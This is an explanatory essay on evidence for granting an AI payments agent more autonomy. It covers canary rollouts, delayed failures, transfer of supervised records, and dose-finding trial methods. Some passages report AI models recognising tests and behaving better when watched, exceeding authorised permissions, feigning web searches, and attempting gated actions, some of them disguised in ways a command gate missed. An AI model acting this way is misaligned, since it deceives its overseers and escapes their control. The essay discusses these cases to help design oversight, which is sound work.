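In one case at Netflix, a bug stopped videos from playing on some devices, and the sequential test detected the drop in video starts after 11 seconds. In another, the test detected an increase in the time videos took to start after 65 seconds. Lindon and colleagues say the older method would have needed at least 30 minutes. They chose both examples themselves, but the speed is believable because a playback failure is noticeable within seconds and Netflix has a huge number of viewers. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reports that such canary tests finish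 even sooner if the analyst adjusts for other data about the devices.

Sequential tests make frequent checks statistically valid, but they don't reveal a wrong payment any earlier. They also become harder to use when evidence arrives slowly. Lindon and colleagues caution that their method for counting events assumes a steady rate, which probably won't hold over a long canary.

Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 1)* (2023) describes the related "peeking problem 2.0", which arises when each user in a test contributes several measurements over time. A payment that looks correct on day 10 but wrong on day 40 causes the same problem, because it changes data the director has already analysed. She can avoid this by counting each payment once, at a fixed age such as 30 days.

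Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* says the choice of test should depend on whether data arrive in batches or continuously, and on whether the experimenter can estimate the maximum sample size. The accounts department gets its evidence in monthly batches and knows roughly how many payments to expect, so a group sequential test suits it. This type of test, which Spotify uses, has a planned number of looks at the data and a stricter threshold at each than a single-look test would need.

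### A one-day canary with a 30-day delay

At 20 payments a day, a 5% canary would be a single payment. Suppose instead that a larger company makes 1,000 payments a day and that its agent gets 2% of them wrong, though nobody knows this. A one-day canary on 5% of the payments would cover 50 of them, and on average one would be wrong. If mistakes surfaced immediately, the company would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one that day.

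Now suppose that mistakes surface after an exponentially distributed delay with a mean of 30 days. By the end of the day, the 50 payments are half a day old on average, and only about 1.6% of any mistakes among them will have surfaced. The chance of seeing at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.016)^50 ≈ 1.6%

So the canary would almost certainly show no mistakes. If the company follows the same 50 payments for another 30 days, the chance of seeing a mistake rises to about 47%. However long it waits, the chance can't exceed 64%, because there is a 36% chance that all 50 payments are correct.

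A fixed delay is worse. If every mistake surfaces exactly 30 days after the payment, the one-day canary is certain to show no mistakes, and the company moves to full launch on day 2. The agent then makes 20 wrong payments a day, or about 600 before the first of them surfaces. A mistake made during the canary would surface only one day earlier.

Canaries work well for Netflix because its failures appear quickly and its traffic is heavy. Waze, the navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, which leaves three quarters that they would not prevent. Google Cloud, Waze's vendor, published the estimate.

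Google's rule for slower systems, such as those that encode video, is that the canary should last at least as long as the system takes to process one unit of work. For a payment, that unit has to include the month-end reconciliation as well as the transfer.

### Longer stages and their cost

The obvious fix is to make each stage last as long as the failure delay. The larger company could keep the canary at 5% for a month, or widen it in steps. With a fixed delay of 30 days, mistakes from the first day surface on day 31. The next table shows what each schedule has cost by the end of day 31, assuming a clerk takes one minute to approve a payment and catches every mistake.

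| Schedule | Wrong payments sent | Payments that still needed approval | Clerks' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for 1 day, then everything | 601 | 950 | 16 hours |
| 5% for 14 days, then 25% for 17 days | 99 | 26,050 | 434 hours |
| 5% for 31 days | 31 | 29,450 | 491 hours |

At a failure rate of 2%, the clerks spend 50 minutes on approvals for each wrong payment they prevent, which is probably less time than it takes to recover a duplicate payment from a supplier. If they catch only half of the mistakes, that rises to 100 minutes. For an agent that gets only 0.1% of payments wrong, they spend about 17 hours per mistake, and for an agent that never fails, all the extra hours go to finding that out. The company can't know in advance which of these cases applies to its agent.

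After the agent has made 600 canary payments over 12 days, the company can pause the canary and return all payments to the clerks for 30 days while those 600 mature. If no mistakes have surfaced by day 42, and people would have noticed any by then, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.5%. An agent with a 2% failure rate would have sent 12 wrong payments by day 42, compared with 42 if the canary had continued. The pause adds 25 hours to the clerks' work. If the agent made all 600 payments on a single day, they would mature by day 31, but one day may not include a month end or payments to less frequent suppliers.

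The second repair is to keep following the early payments after the rollout has moved on. This takes little extra work if the company already tags each payment and traces its outcome. The canary's payments are always the oldest, so they give the earliest warning. But the lead is only as long as the time between stages, which is why a one-day lead was nearly useless.

The company can also keep a comparison group after full launch, as a baseline for any later rise in mistakes. If clerks still approve 5% of payments, they spend 50 minutes a day on this and provide 4,500 comparison payments in 90 days. If approval reduces the share of wrong payments from 2% to 0.5%, about 22 of the 4,500 will turn out to be wrong, compared with about 90 if the agent had acted alone, so the difference is easy to see.

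Caps on volume and value limit the harm even if every estimate of how long failures take to appear is wrong. A canary that can send at most £500 per payment and £10,000 a day puts no more than £310,000 at risk over 31 days, even if every payment is wrong. But the evidence then covers only small invoices. Large contracts have more complicated terms and bigger discounts, so when the company raises the caps, it should treat the larger payments as almost a new canary.

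### Designs for agents in 2026

Several 2026 papers adapt these methods to AI agents. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) covers agents that propose changes to their own instructions, memory or tools. Each change passes through four states. It starts as a "Candidate", a version that nobody may alter. It becomes "Audit-passed" once it has met statistical tests on fresh cases and obeyed mandatory rules, such as limits on which tools it can use. In the "Canary" state, it runs with restricted traffic, permissions or workload. It becomes "Committed", or permanent, if it meets criteria that the organisation set before the canary began. A company could put a new permission through the same states.

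The audit also checks the grader, whether human or automated. Lonkar simulated 3,000 campaigns, each with ten candidate changes and a grader strongly biased in their favour. At least one harmful change passed in 2,997 campaigns without a correction for the bias, and in none with a correction based on a separate sample. But when that sample understated the bias, harmful changes passed in all 3,000. A grader who judges payments the day after the agent makes them has a similar bias, because nearly all of them look right then. If the company calibrates the grader against outcomes that are also only a day old, it won't discover the bias.

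These audits need a lot of data. In one of Lonkar's planning examples, the first candidate requires about 85,000 cases per test, which is 85 days of payments even at the larger company.

Lonkar requires the canary stage to have an explicit stopping condition and an explicit authority to stop. The agent may not change itself during this stage, because the organisation would then be monitoring a version it had never audited. Anyone who checks the results repeatedly must use a sequential test or a hard limit. A hard limit suits serious mistakes, such as any payment to an unknown account, but it is too strict for ordinary mistakes because it would often stop an agent with an acceptable failure rate.

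Lonkar's scheme bases the length of a canary on how risky the change is. Lonkar, an independent researcher, has not tried it on a real agent. For supplier payments, the time failures take to appear should set the minimum length, because even a low-risk change can cause failures that appear late.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested staged rollouts on simulated robots. Over six rounds of upgrades, new versions of a robot's skills went through checks, a sandbox (an isolated test environment), shadow mode, a controlled launch and monitoring. Installing every new version immediately gave a task success rate of 72.9%, but by the last round 60% of the launches were unsafe. The staged process had no unsafe launches and a success rate of 67.4%, which is 5.5 percentage points lower. Shadow mode revealed 40% of the faults in the upgrades, all of which the sandbox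 had missed. This supports testing on real inputs before launch, but a simulated robot's failures, such as dropping an object, can appear within seconds, so the results may not apply to failures that appear late.

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that extract information from documents. The system comes from FlowX.AI, the software vendor where the paper's authors work. A proposed fix must first beat the current version on a fixed set of test cases. It then handles about 10% of live traffic, and the software rolls it back automatically if its results get worse.

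Răduță and colleagues give the example of an invented insurer whose agent reads claims. A fix raises the agent's correctness from 0.72 to 0.88, and the new version goes on to a canary although the insurer's target is 0.90, so beating the current version is evidently enough. Google advises using absolute standards as well, but its reason is that a bad canary can also degrade the comparison group. Răduță and colleagues favour quick checks, such as whether the lines of an invoice add up to its total. These would help a payments agent, but they would not catch a duplicate invoice, because its lines also add up correctly.

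*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. It proposes an "assurance contract" for each level of autonomy, which specifies the tools the agent may use, the evidence and independent checks it needs, its budget, and the requirements for rollout, rollback and auditing. The survey finds fairly strong evidence for agents that only read data and diagnose problems, but much less complete evidence for agents that change settings or act on their own, where a staged rollout matters most.

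### What a rollback can't undo

Restoring an old configuration changes what the agent does next, but it doesn't undo the transfers the agent has already made or the emails suppliers have already read. If the larger company discovers the first duplicate on day 31 and rolls back that evening, about 600 wrong payments are still undiscovered. With a fixed delay of 30 days, they will surface at about 20 a day for another month unless someone searches the log for them first.

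Rollback may also be incomplete. Suppose that during the canary the agent saved a supplier's new bank details from a fraudulent email. If the company restores the old instructions but not the old memory, the earlier version will still use the fraudulent details. The company also has to cancel any transfers to that account waiting in the bank's queue. Lonkar recommends preparing and testing the whole recovery procedure in advance, including a copy of the agent's memory. Even in the simulation by Qin and colleagues, rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of the cases where a skill got worse after launch.

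For effects outside the system, the company needs compensating actions, meaning new actions that offset the old ones. The clerk can ask a supplier to refund a duplicate payment, or she can deduct it from the next invoice. She can move a payment to the right invoice with a correcting entry and send a second email to correct the first. Each takes time and can go wrong. If she deducts a duplicate payment and the supplier also refunds it, the company has underpaid. For money that has gone to a fraudster, there may be no compensating action. Lonkar advises organisations to identify such irreversible actions before enabling an agent and to control them more strictly.

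A payment is easiest to reverse before it is sent. If the agent schedules each transfer for the invoice's due date, the clerk may have up to 30 days to cancel it, and many duplicates would show up at the month-end reconciliation before the second payment went out. The company would lose some early-payment discounts, and the delay wouldn't help with invoices that are due immediately.

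## Whether a supervised record predicts unsupervised behaviour

Suppose the finance director waits until day 120, when all 600 payments have matured, and random audits find nothing wrong with them. She has good evidence about payments that the agent proposed and the clerk approved. But the head of accounts wants her to allow payments that no clerk approves, and may later want to add new kinds of supplier or use a newer version of the agent. How well the old evidence applies depends on what changes.

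### What the clerk's approval hides

Taneja and Weber raise this problem with their own gate, which counts the actions a person has approved and stops asking her once the count is high enough. If she was rejecting the bad proposals, the clean record is evidence about her rather than the agent. The count puts an upper bound on the failure rate with review, but the operator needs to know the rate without it. Taneja and Weber know of no way to infer that rate from the count alone.

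The gap can be large. Let e be the chance that the agent proposes a wrong payment and c the chance that the clerk rejects a wrong one. If she never rejects a correct payment, the share of wrong payments among those that go out is

e(1 − c) / (1 − e × c)

If the agent gets 5% of its proposals wrong and the clerk catches 90% of those, only 0.52% of the payments that leave the bank are wrong. If payments then stop needing her approval, the rate rises to 5%, or one wrong payment a day.

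The company can anticipate this if it logs every proposal before the clerk sees it, along with her decision, any changes she makes and her reasons. Suppose the agent made 620 proposals, and she rejected 20 as wrong and approved 600 that turned out to be correct. The payment log would show only the 600 correct payments, but the proposal log would show that the agent was wrong 3.2% of the time.

A clerk can improve the record without rejecting anything. She may correct an amount before approving it, ask a supplier for a clearer invoice or keep the awkward invoices for herself. The argument may therefore apply even in the director's case, where the clerk has rejected nothing. But it is weaker than Taneja and Weber suggest against a gate that resets after every rejection, because a long run on such a gate can't contain any rejected proposals.

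A lack of rejections also means little if the clerk isn't paying attention. If her review is the only evidence, 600 proposals without a rejection count as only 600 × c, where c is the probability that she notices a wrong payment. If she noticed wrong payments as rarely as Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command (13.6% of the time), the 600 proposals would count as about 82, and the upper bound on the agent's failure rate would be 3.7%. The company can estimate c by planting wrong proposals in her queue.

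Even a complete log of an agent's proposals doesn't show what it would do once its actions took effect. Taneja and Weber had an agent install add-ons whose instructions included an action that their gate never allows without approval. The agent attempted such an action in 23 of 53 cases, and the gate stopped it every time. In an earlier version of the experiment, the agent attempted one in only 4 of 54 cases. Taneja and Weber think the main reason for the difference is that the agent's permitted commands ran in the later version. In a pilot where those commands didn't run, the agent used up its few turns checking whether its tools worked and never reached the installation. Other details also changed between the two experiments, so the difference can't be attributed to this change alone. But shadow mode has the same weakness, because nothing the agent proposes there takes effect.

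### New tasks and new versions

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much a good record in one setting should count in another. For example, a self-driving car has driven in City A without a fatal accident, and its maker wants to use it in City B. The same calculation applies when the maker replaces version A of the software with version B. The question has since become practical, with Waymo's driverless taxis open to the public in 10 American cities by early 2026 (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*).

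Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference. Their assessor wants to be 95% confident that a self-driving car's fatality rate in City B is no higher than that of human drivers. She starts with 90% confidence that the car's fatality rate in City A is at least 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and some confidence, φ, that the car is no more dangerous in City B than in City A.

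For City A, 69 million miles without a fatality would be enough to make that claim. If φ, the assessor's confidence that City B is no worse than City A, is 100%, the same miles are also enough for City B. If φ is 99%, the car needs about 19 million more miles in City B. If φ is 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what it needed in City A, even though the assessor already has the City A record and thinks City B is probably no worse.

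Zhao and colleagues call this an apparent paradox. The assessor starts with a strong belief about how safe the car is in City A, but her only belief about City B is a comparison with City A. The method assumes the worst case this comparison allows, a 20% chance that the car is only just too dangerous in City B. She could ignore City A and assess City B from scratch, but she would then need separate grounds for a strong belief about City B.

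The same formula works for payments. Suppose the 600 payments all went to domestic suppliers, and the head of accounts now wants the agent to pay foreign ones. As before, the director starts 75% confident that the agent gets no more than 1 in 10,000 domestic payments wrong. She wants to be 95% confident that it gets fewer than 0.5% of foreign payments wrong. If she sees every failure at once, she needs this many clean foreign payments:

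| Her confidence that foreign payments are no riskier | After 600 clean domestic payments | After 10,000 | After 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0 | 0 | 334 |
| 90% | 255 | 422 | 830 |
| 80% | 418 | 598 | 1,005 |

If she could defend 75% confidence in the agent's foreign payments directly, she would need 376.

Oddly, a longer domestic record can increase the number of foreign payments she needs. With no domestic record, she would need 474 foreign payments at 90% confidence. The first thousand or so domestic payments reduce this to about 240, but after that the number starts to rise again.

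Zhao and colleagues call this record "too good to be true". An agent that gets 1 in 10,000 payments wrong has only a 5% chance of making 30,000 without a mistake, so a record that long suggests that the agent almost never fails on domestic payments. But this makes "no riskier than domestic payments" a very demanding standard, and an agent can fall short of it and be bad at foreign payments. The director's 10% doubt about the comparison therefore grows as the domestic record gets longer.

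This is a worst-case calculation, and a sensible director would probably revise her beliefs before concluding that good domestic work makes an agent bad at foreign payments. But more domestic payments can't replace reasons to think the two kinds of payment are alike. She can look for those reasons by comparing invoice formats, currencies and bank details, though she still has to judge for herself how similar the two kinds are. Until she has found enough reasons, she can have the clerk approve foreign payments.

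### Replaying old work through a new version

A new version of a model can behave very differently from the old one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is only one test, run by the company that sells both models, but a user who relied on Sol's record to predict Astra's behaviour in it would have expected far too many violations.

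One remedy is to test the new version on tasks that users gave an earlier one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. They had the new model write the next reply, and an automated grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the misbehaviour rates in these replies to forecast the rates after release, then compared the two.

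The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

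Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service rather than from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. But agents are harder to simulate than chatbots, because their next step depends on files, databases and websites that may have changed. Letting an untested agent act on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

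Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to the network. A model that tried to tell the imitation from the real session did no better than chance. OpenAI later simulated GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

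The payments company could replay its 600 old invoices in the same way. This would quickly show whether the new version misreads a familiar format, but not how it handles an invoice unlike any of the 600, and it would probably miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a million replayed conversations are unlikely to include a failure that happens once in 10 million.

### Longer unattended work

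An unsupervised agent may also work for longer and make more attempts at a task than anyone tested. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for dangerous capabilities, such as acquiring resources or setting up the agent's own infrastructure. The evaluator hopes the agent will fail these tests, so a "clean sheet" is a record with no successes.

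Complete successes at such tasks are rare, so evaluators divide each task into milestones and start the agent at each one from a prepared state. In a 2024 evaluation, two of Google's Gemini models each failed all ten unguided trials at all four milestones of one task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts at individual milestones a deployed agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%.

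The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the 40 failed trials support the 1% limit for 169 attempts (185 with a computer-assisted proof). If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the same trials support that limit for only 10 attempts.

At 97.5% confidence, 40 failures in 40 attempts don't rule out a success rate of about 8.8% at each milestone, since (1 − 0.088)^40 is about 0.025. At that rate, an agent that starts again after each failure has only about a 1 in 16,600 chance of passing all four milestones in a single run. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, however many failures come between them. After 100 attempts, its chance of completing the task could be as high as 98%, compared with about 0.6% for the agent that starts again.

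Supervising an agent may also reset it. A clerk who closes the session every evening clears away half-finished work, while an agent left alone for weeks may keep its notes, files and logins. Keeping them can prolong even ordinary mistakes. If an agent misreads a supplier's bank details and saves them, it will repeat the mistake on later invoices until someone notices, whereas an agent that starts afresh with each invoice may make it only once.

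The company can wipe the agent's memory between sessions, but it then loses anything useful the agent has learned. If it keeps the memory, it needs far more evidence. With four milestones, to show that the risk stays below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, it needs about 1,200 failed trials if failures erase all progress, and about 16 million if they erase none.

Even those numbers depend on an assumption that the trials don't test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that, whatever has happened before, the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the prepared state. This fails if the agent improves with practice. It can also fail if successes share a cause. An agent that trusts a forged email at one step will probably trust it at the next, so passing both steps is about as likely as passing one. The numbers also depend on the milestones being the only route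 to the goal.

### Inputs that someone chooses

The 600 invoices presumably came from suppliers who wanted the company to pay them correctly. An agent that fails on one ordinary invoice in a thousand might fail every time on a particular kind of forgery, and a fraudster would look for that kind and send only that. Fraudsters also have more reason to try once no clerk is checking. The failure rate in the record is an average over the invoices that happened to arrive, so it doesn't limit the failure rate on invoices designed to deceive the agent.

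*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that an adversary who does nothing until the system is approved leaves the same record as no adversary, so waiting for a longer record doesn't solve the problem. Continued observation can limit the damage if someone is ready to withdraw the approval, but the system then completes fewer tasks.

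The company can test the agent on forged invoices and put fixed rules between it and the bank, such as the list of approved accounts. But its testers will only try forgeries they have thought of, and rules can have gaps. When Taneja and Weber rewrote dangerous commands in eight ways that didn't change their effect, their gate detected an average of 52% of them. They say the gate isn't built to withstand someone who knows how it works. A list of approved accounts is much harder to get around, as long as the agent can't add to it.

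### Agents that can recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently when it recognises that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 language models records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. When given one of each, the weakest models rated the test as more test-like 76% of the time and the best did so 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

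Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they think about it unprompted or change their behaviour because of it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on interpreting language models, cites evidence that some do change their behaviour. In tests for covert misbehaviour, models misbehaved less when they reasoned openly about being in a test, and more when researchers removed that reasoning.

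Awareness of being tested may have only a limited effect on behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that when researchers at Anthropic suppressed this awareness, the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that awareness explained only part of the model's improvement, and did not think the model was trying to fool its evaluators.

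A supervised record can't settle how an agent will behave unsupervised. An agent that is careful with every payment and one that is careful only when it expects someone to check would both produce the same 600 clean payments under the clerk's approval. If the director thinks the first kind is 49 times as likely as the second, she should still think so after 600,000 such payments, because both kinds are equally likely to produce them.

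To learn more, the clerk has to make checked and unchecked payments look the same to the agent. After the agent submits a payment, the software could decide at random whether she sees it before it goes out. The agent's instructions would not mention which payments she checks. If the agent can't tell the two groups apart, how it handles the checked payments is a fair guide to how it handles the others.

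Replaying real work helps for the same reason. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

It is hard to be sure that a model hasn't recognised a test disguised as real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, compares how often the model mentions being in a test during safety tests and during real use, but cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. A payments agent might also work out which payments a clerk has checked from how quickly each one goes out.

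### Why supervised records still count

Companies also give people authority based on how they performed under supervision. A manager checks a new clerk's payments for a few months and then lets her make payments up to a limit on her own. The manager never proves that the clerk will be as careful alone, but the arrangement usually works.

An agent's supervised record is only partly comparable to a clerk's probation. Employers have long experience of how clerks behave after probation, and a clerk has a job to lose. A vendor may also replace an agent with a new version overnight, which can't happen with a clerk. But a company can test an agent on thousands of old invoices and keep using the exact version it tested, and it can't do either with a clerk. Trust in people also has limits. Taneja and Weber note that a bank checks a customer's identity when it opens an account but still screens every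 transfer afterwards.

Requiring proof before any unsupervised work would also be self-defeating. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the same problem for cars. Simulation and supervised driving can't provide enough miles for high confidence in safety, so developers can't have that confidence until after they deploy the cars. The paper proposes basing the decision to deploy on sound engineering, testing, a good safety culture and feedback from the cars already on the road.

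The best way to handle differences between old and new conditions is to keep each change small. If the director is 99% confident that a change makes payments no riskier, she can rely entirely on the 600 old ones, according to the calculation by Zhao and colleagues. OpenAI's forecasts also support this. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous version worked about as well overall as replaying conversations. Forecasts from replays of recent conversations had an average error of 1.75-fold, compared with 2.44-fold for replays of public ones from 2023 and 2024.

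Small doubts add up, though. After ten changes, each with a 1% chance of making payments riskier, the director may be only about 90% confident that the work is no riskier than when she started. At 90% confidence, she would need 255 clean payments under the new conditions, so she has to keep collecting evidence as the conditions change.

Some changes are also hard to divide into small steps. If the company drops the clerk's approval for 5% of payments, little changes for the company as a whole, but each of those payments goes out with no check. These payments are the first direct evidence of how the agent behaves without her approval.

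## Rules for widening autonomy while outcomes are pending

The finance director won't know for weeks whether the first payments the agent makes without approval were right, and by then it will have made hundreds more. She can only widen its autonomy while some outcomes are still unknown.

She could wait until every payment she relies on has matured. She could ignore the delay and count every payment without a known mistake as correct. Or she could weight each payment by the probability that she would have learned of a mistake by now.

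Suppose she will stop requiring approval once she is 95% confident that the agent gets no more than 1% of payments wrong. That takes 299 clean payments whose outcomes she fully knows, or a larger number of partly observed ones with the same effective record size. At 20 payments a day, a clean record qualifies on these days:

| How the director treats the delay | Day on which a clean record qualifies |
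|---|---|
| Ignores it | 15 |
| Weights payments, assuming exponential delays with a mean of 30 days | 36 |
| Weights payments, assuming that every mistake surfaces after exactly 30 days | 45 |
| Weights payments, assuming the exponential delays and that half of mistakes go unnoticed | About 55 |
| Waits until 300 payments are 90 days old | 105 |

If an agent gets 1% of payments wrong, a test at 95% confidence should pass it no more than 5% of the time. If the director ignores the delay before errors appear and decides on day 15, that agent has a 53% chance of passing, assuming exponential delays. Her 300 payments provide only as much evidence as about 64 with known outcomes, so the true upper bound on the error rate is 4.7%.

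Waiting is safer but leaves most of the evidence unused. By day 105 the agent has made 2,100 payments, and the rule uses only the oldest 300. With weighting, the whole record would count as about 1,520 payments and give a bound of 0.2%, one-fifth of the bound she asked for. Waiting also doesn't help with mistakes that nobody ever notices.

Weighting uses all the evidence, but the result depends on the delays she assumes. If she assumed a mean delay of 60 days instead of 30, the agent would qualify on about day 48 instead of day 36.

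### How cancer trials count unfinished follow-up

Cancer researchers face the same choice in phase I trials, which look for the highest dose of a treatment that patients can tolerate. They start with a low dose and raise it for later patients if few earlier ones have a dose-limiting toxicity, meaning a side effect serious enough to count against the dose. Most such trials watch for severe side effects only during the first cycle of treatment, but Barnett, Boix and colleagues (2022), in *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities*, cite a review of 445 patients in which 57% of severe side effects appeared after that cycle.

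*Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Yin, Mander and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one patient joins each week and doctors observe each for four weeks. When the fifth patient arrives, the outcomes of three earlier patients may still be pending. Stopping recruitment until they are known makes the trial longer and more expensive, while ignoring them makes the dose look safer than it is.

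The time-to-event continual reassessment method, which Cheung and Chappell proposed in 2000, weights the pending patients instead. van Werkhoven, Hinsley and colleagues (2020), in *Practicalities in running early-phase trials*, set out the usual version. Doctors choose an observation window of length T. A patient who has gone t days without a toxicity gets the weight w = t/T, and one who has had a toxicity gets a weight of 1. The likelihood of the results so far is

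L(β) = ∏ [wᵢ F(xᵢ, β)]^yᵢ × [1 − wᵢ F(xᵢ, β)]^(1 − yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if patient i has had a toxicity and 0 otherwise, and F(xᵢ, β) is the modelled chance that dose xᵢ causes one within the window. A common choice is F(x, β) = x^exp(β), where x is the doctors' initial estimate of the dose's toxicity, from 0 to 1. Updating β as results come in shifts the whole curve up or down. After each update, the next patient receives the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target.

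Suppose the model's estimated chance of toxicity at a certain dose is 30%. A patient who has finished the window without toxicity contributes a factor of 0.70. A patient halfway through contributes 0.85, and one who started this morning contributes almost 1, which has almost no effect on the estimate.

For an agent with a single level of autonomy and no known failures, the formula reduces to the product of 1 − wᵢe over all its actions, which is the same product that gives the effective record size. The weights differ because t/T assumes that a toxicity is equally likely to appear at any time in the window. With those weights and a 90-day window, the payments agent would qualify on day 52. With exponential delays averaging 30 days, it would qualify on day 36 because most mistakes would appear sooner.

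Researchers can choose other weights. Van Werkhoven and colleagues describe a lung cancer trial of the drug olaparib in which the first three months of a one-year window carried half the weight, because the doctors expected about half of the toxicities by then. But such choices are often hard to check. Yin and colleagues reviewed 61 trials that used the method and found that 35 did not report when toxicities occurred. Only five published enough detail to reproduce the final analysis.

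Acting before follow-up is complete can save a lot of time. Yin and colleagues reconstructed a 75-week pancreatic cancer trial and estimated that it would have taken 162 weeks if it had waited for each patient's full follow-up.

Weights alone can still allow a decision too early, so trials often add a minimum follow-up. The pancreatic trial required two patients to complete at least nine weeks before anyone received a higher dose. Yet the fifth patient received a higher dose when only the first had done so. Yin and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have counted partial follow-up from several patients as equivalent to full follow-up of two. Partial observations can add up to the required total even when none is long enough to reveal a slow side effect.

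The director could make the same mistake on day 36. Her weighted record qualifies, but she won't learn of any duplicate payments from the first month until her meeting on day 42. Whatever the weights add up to, she should wait for the results of at least one full month's reconciliation before widening the agent's autonomy.

Van Werkhoven and colleagues suggest comparing the best and worst cases to decide whether a pause is worthwhile. If researchers would choose the same next dose whether all the pending patients have a toxicity or none do, they gain nothing by waiting. With hundreds of payments pending, the worst case would always change the director's decision, but she can ask whether one late mistake would. For her decision to withstand one mistake, the agent needs an effective record of about 474 payments instead of 299. Its record reaches that size on day 48.

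### Eight trial designs compared

Barnett and colleagues simulated eight trial designs that allow for late toxicities. Each trial had six possible doses and at most 30 patients, who joined in groups of three. Doctors followed each patient through three six-week cycles, and a new group started at the beginning of every cycle. The target was a 39.1% chance of toxicity over the three cycles, equivalent to 30% in the first cycle.

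Five of the designs fit a model across all the doses. The other three, the last in the table below, mostly follow a decision table for the current dose. These results come from simulations with the safety rules that real trials use:

| Design | Stopped for safety when every dose was too toxic | Stopped for safety when the lowest dose was right | Average length (weeks) | Average number of patients |
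|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-event method, original form | 63% | 42% | 45 | 17 |
| Time-to-event method, using actual doses | 73% | 50% | 39 | 14 |
| Interval-censored survival model | 29% | 11% | 46 | 17 |
| Proportional odds model | 50% | 26% | 41 | 15 |
| Total toxicity profile | 72% | 25% | 29 | 9 |
| TITE-BOIN | 48% | 28% | 38 | 18 |
| TITE-mTPI2 | 51% | 30% | 57 | 16 |
| Rolling mTPI2 | 53% | 32% | 63 | 16 |

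Lengths and patient numbers are averages over four scenarios. Across all 17 scenarios they studied, Barnett and colleagues rank the interval-censored model first and the time-to-event method with actual doses second. They note that their simulated patients fit the interval-censored model's assumptions unusually well.

The top-ranked design also stopped least often when every dose was too toxic, and in half of those simulations it recommended the lowest dose. It ranks first because it usually finds the right dose when there is one, which matters a great deal in drug development. The finance director might care more about not promoting a bad agent, and she would then prefer a design that stops more readily, even if it turns away many good agents. Using the total toxicity profile doesn't avoid this trade-off, because it tended to stop too early and settle on too low a dose when the right one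 was high.

The comparison shows how weighting methods differ from one another, but not how much better they are than ignoring pending patients or waiting for all of them, because it includes neither of those designs.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

The models use results from one dose to predict the next, on the assumption that toxicity rises fairly smoothly with the dose. The risk from wider autonomy may instead jump suddenly when the clerk goes from approving every payment to approving none, because the agent's own errors then reach the bank for the first time.

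Barnett and colleagues simulated a scenario of this kind, in which the three lowest doses had a 5% chance of toxicity in the first cycle and the three highest had an 80% chance. With few stopping rules, the three designs that rely less on a model did best, choosing the right dose in 83% to 93% of simulations. Most of the eight designs gave the fourth dose, which was far too toxic, to about as many patients as the third. An organisation that assumes risk rises smoothly with autonomy could similarly grant an agent a level of autonomy that is far too risky.

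Doctors also examine their patients, so severe side effects rarely go unnoticed, whereas nobody may look for a missed discount. Phase I trials usually allow a 20% to 30% chance of toxicity, and a few dozen patients are enough to estimate it. A 1% tolerance for the payments agent requires ten times as many observations.

The most dangerous difference from the trials is that one agent failure can lead to others, whereas one patient's side effect doesn't cause another's. An agent that has saved the wrong bank details for a supplier can repeat the mistake on every later invoice, so the harm still pending can be much larger than a count of independent failures suggests. Rules for widening autonomy can use the trials' method of counting unfinished follow-up and their rules about minimum observation, but are better off without the curve.

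### Permission for a limited period

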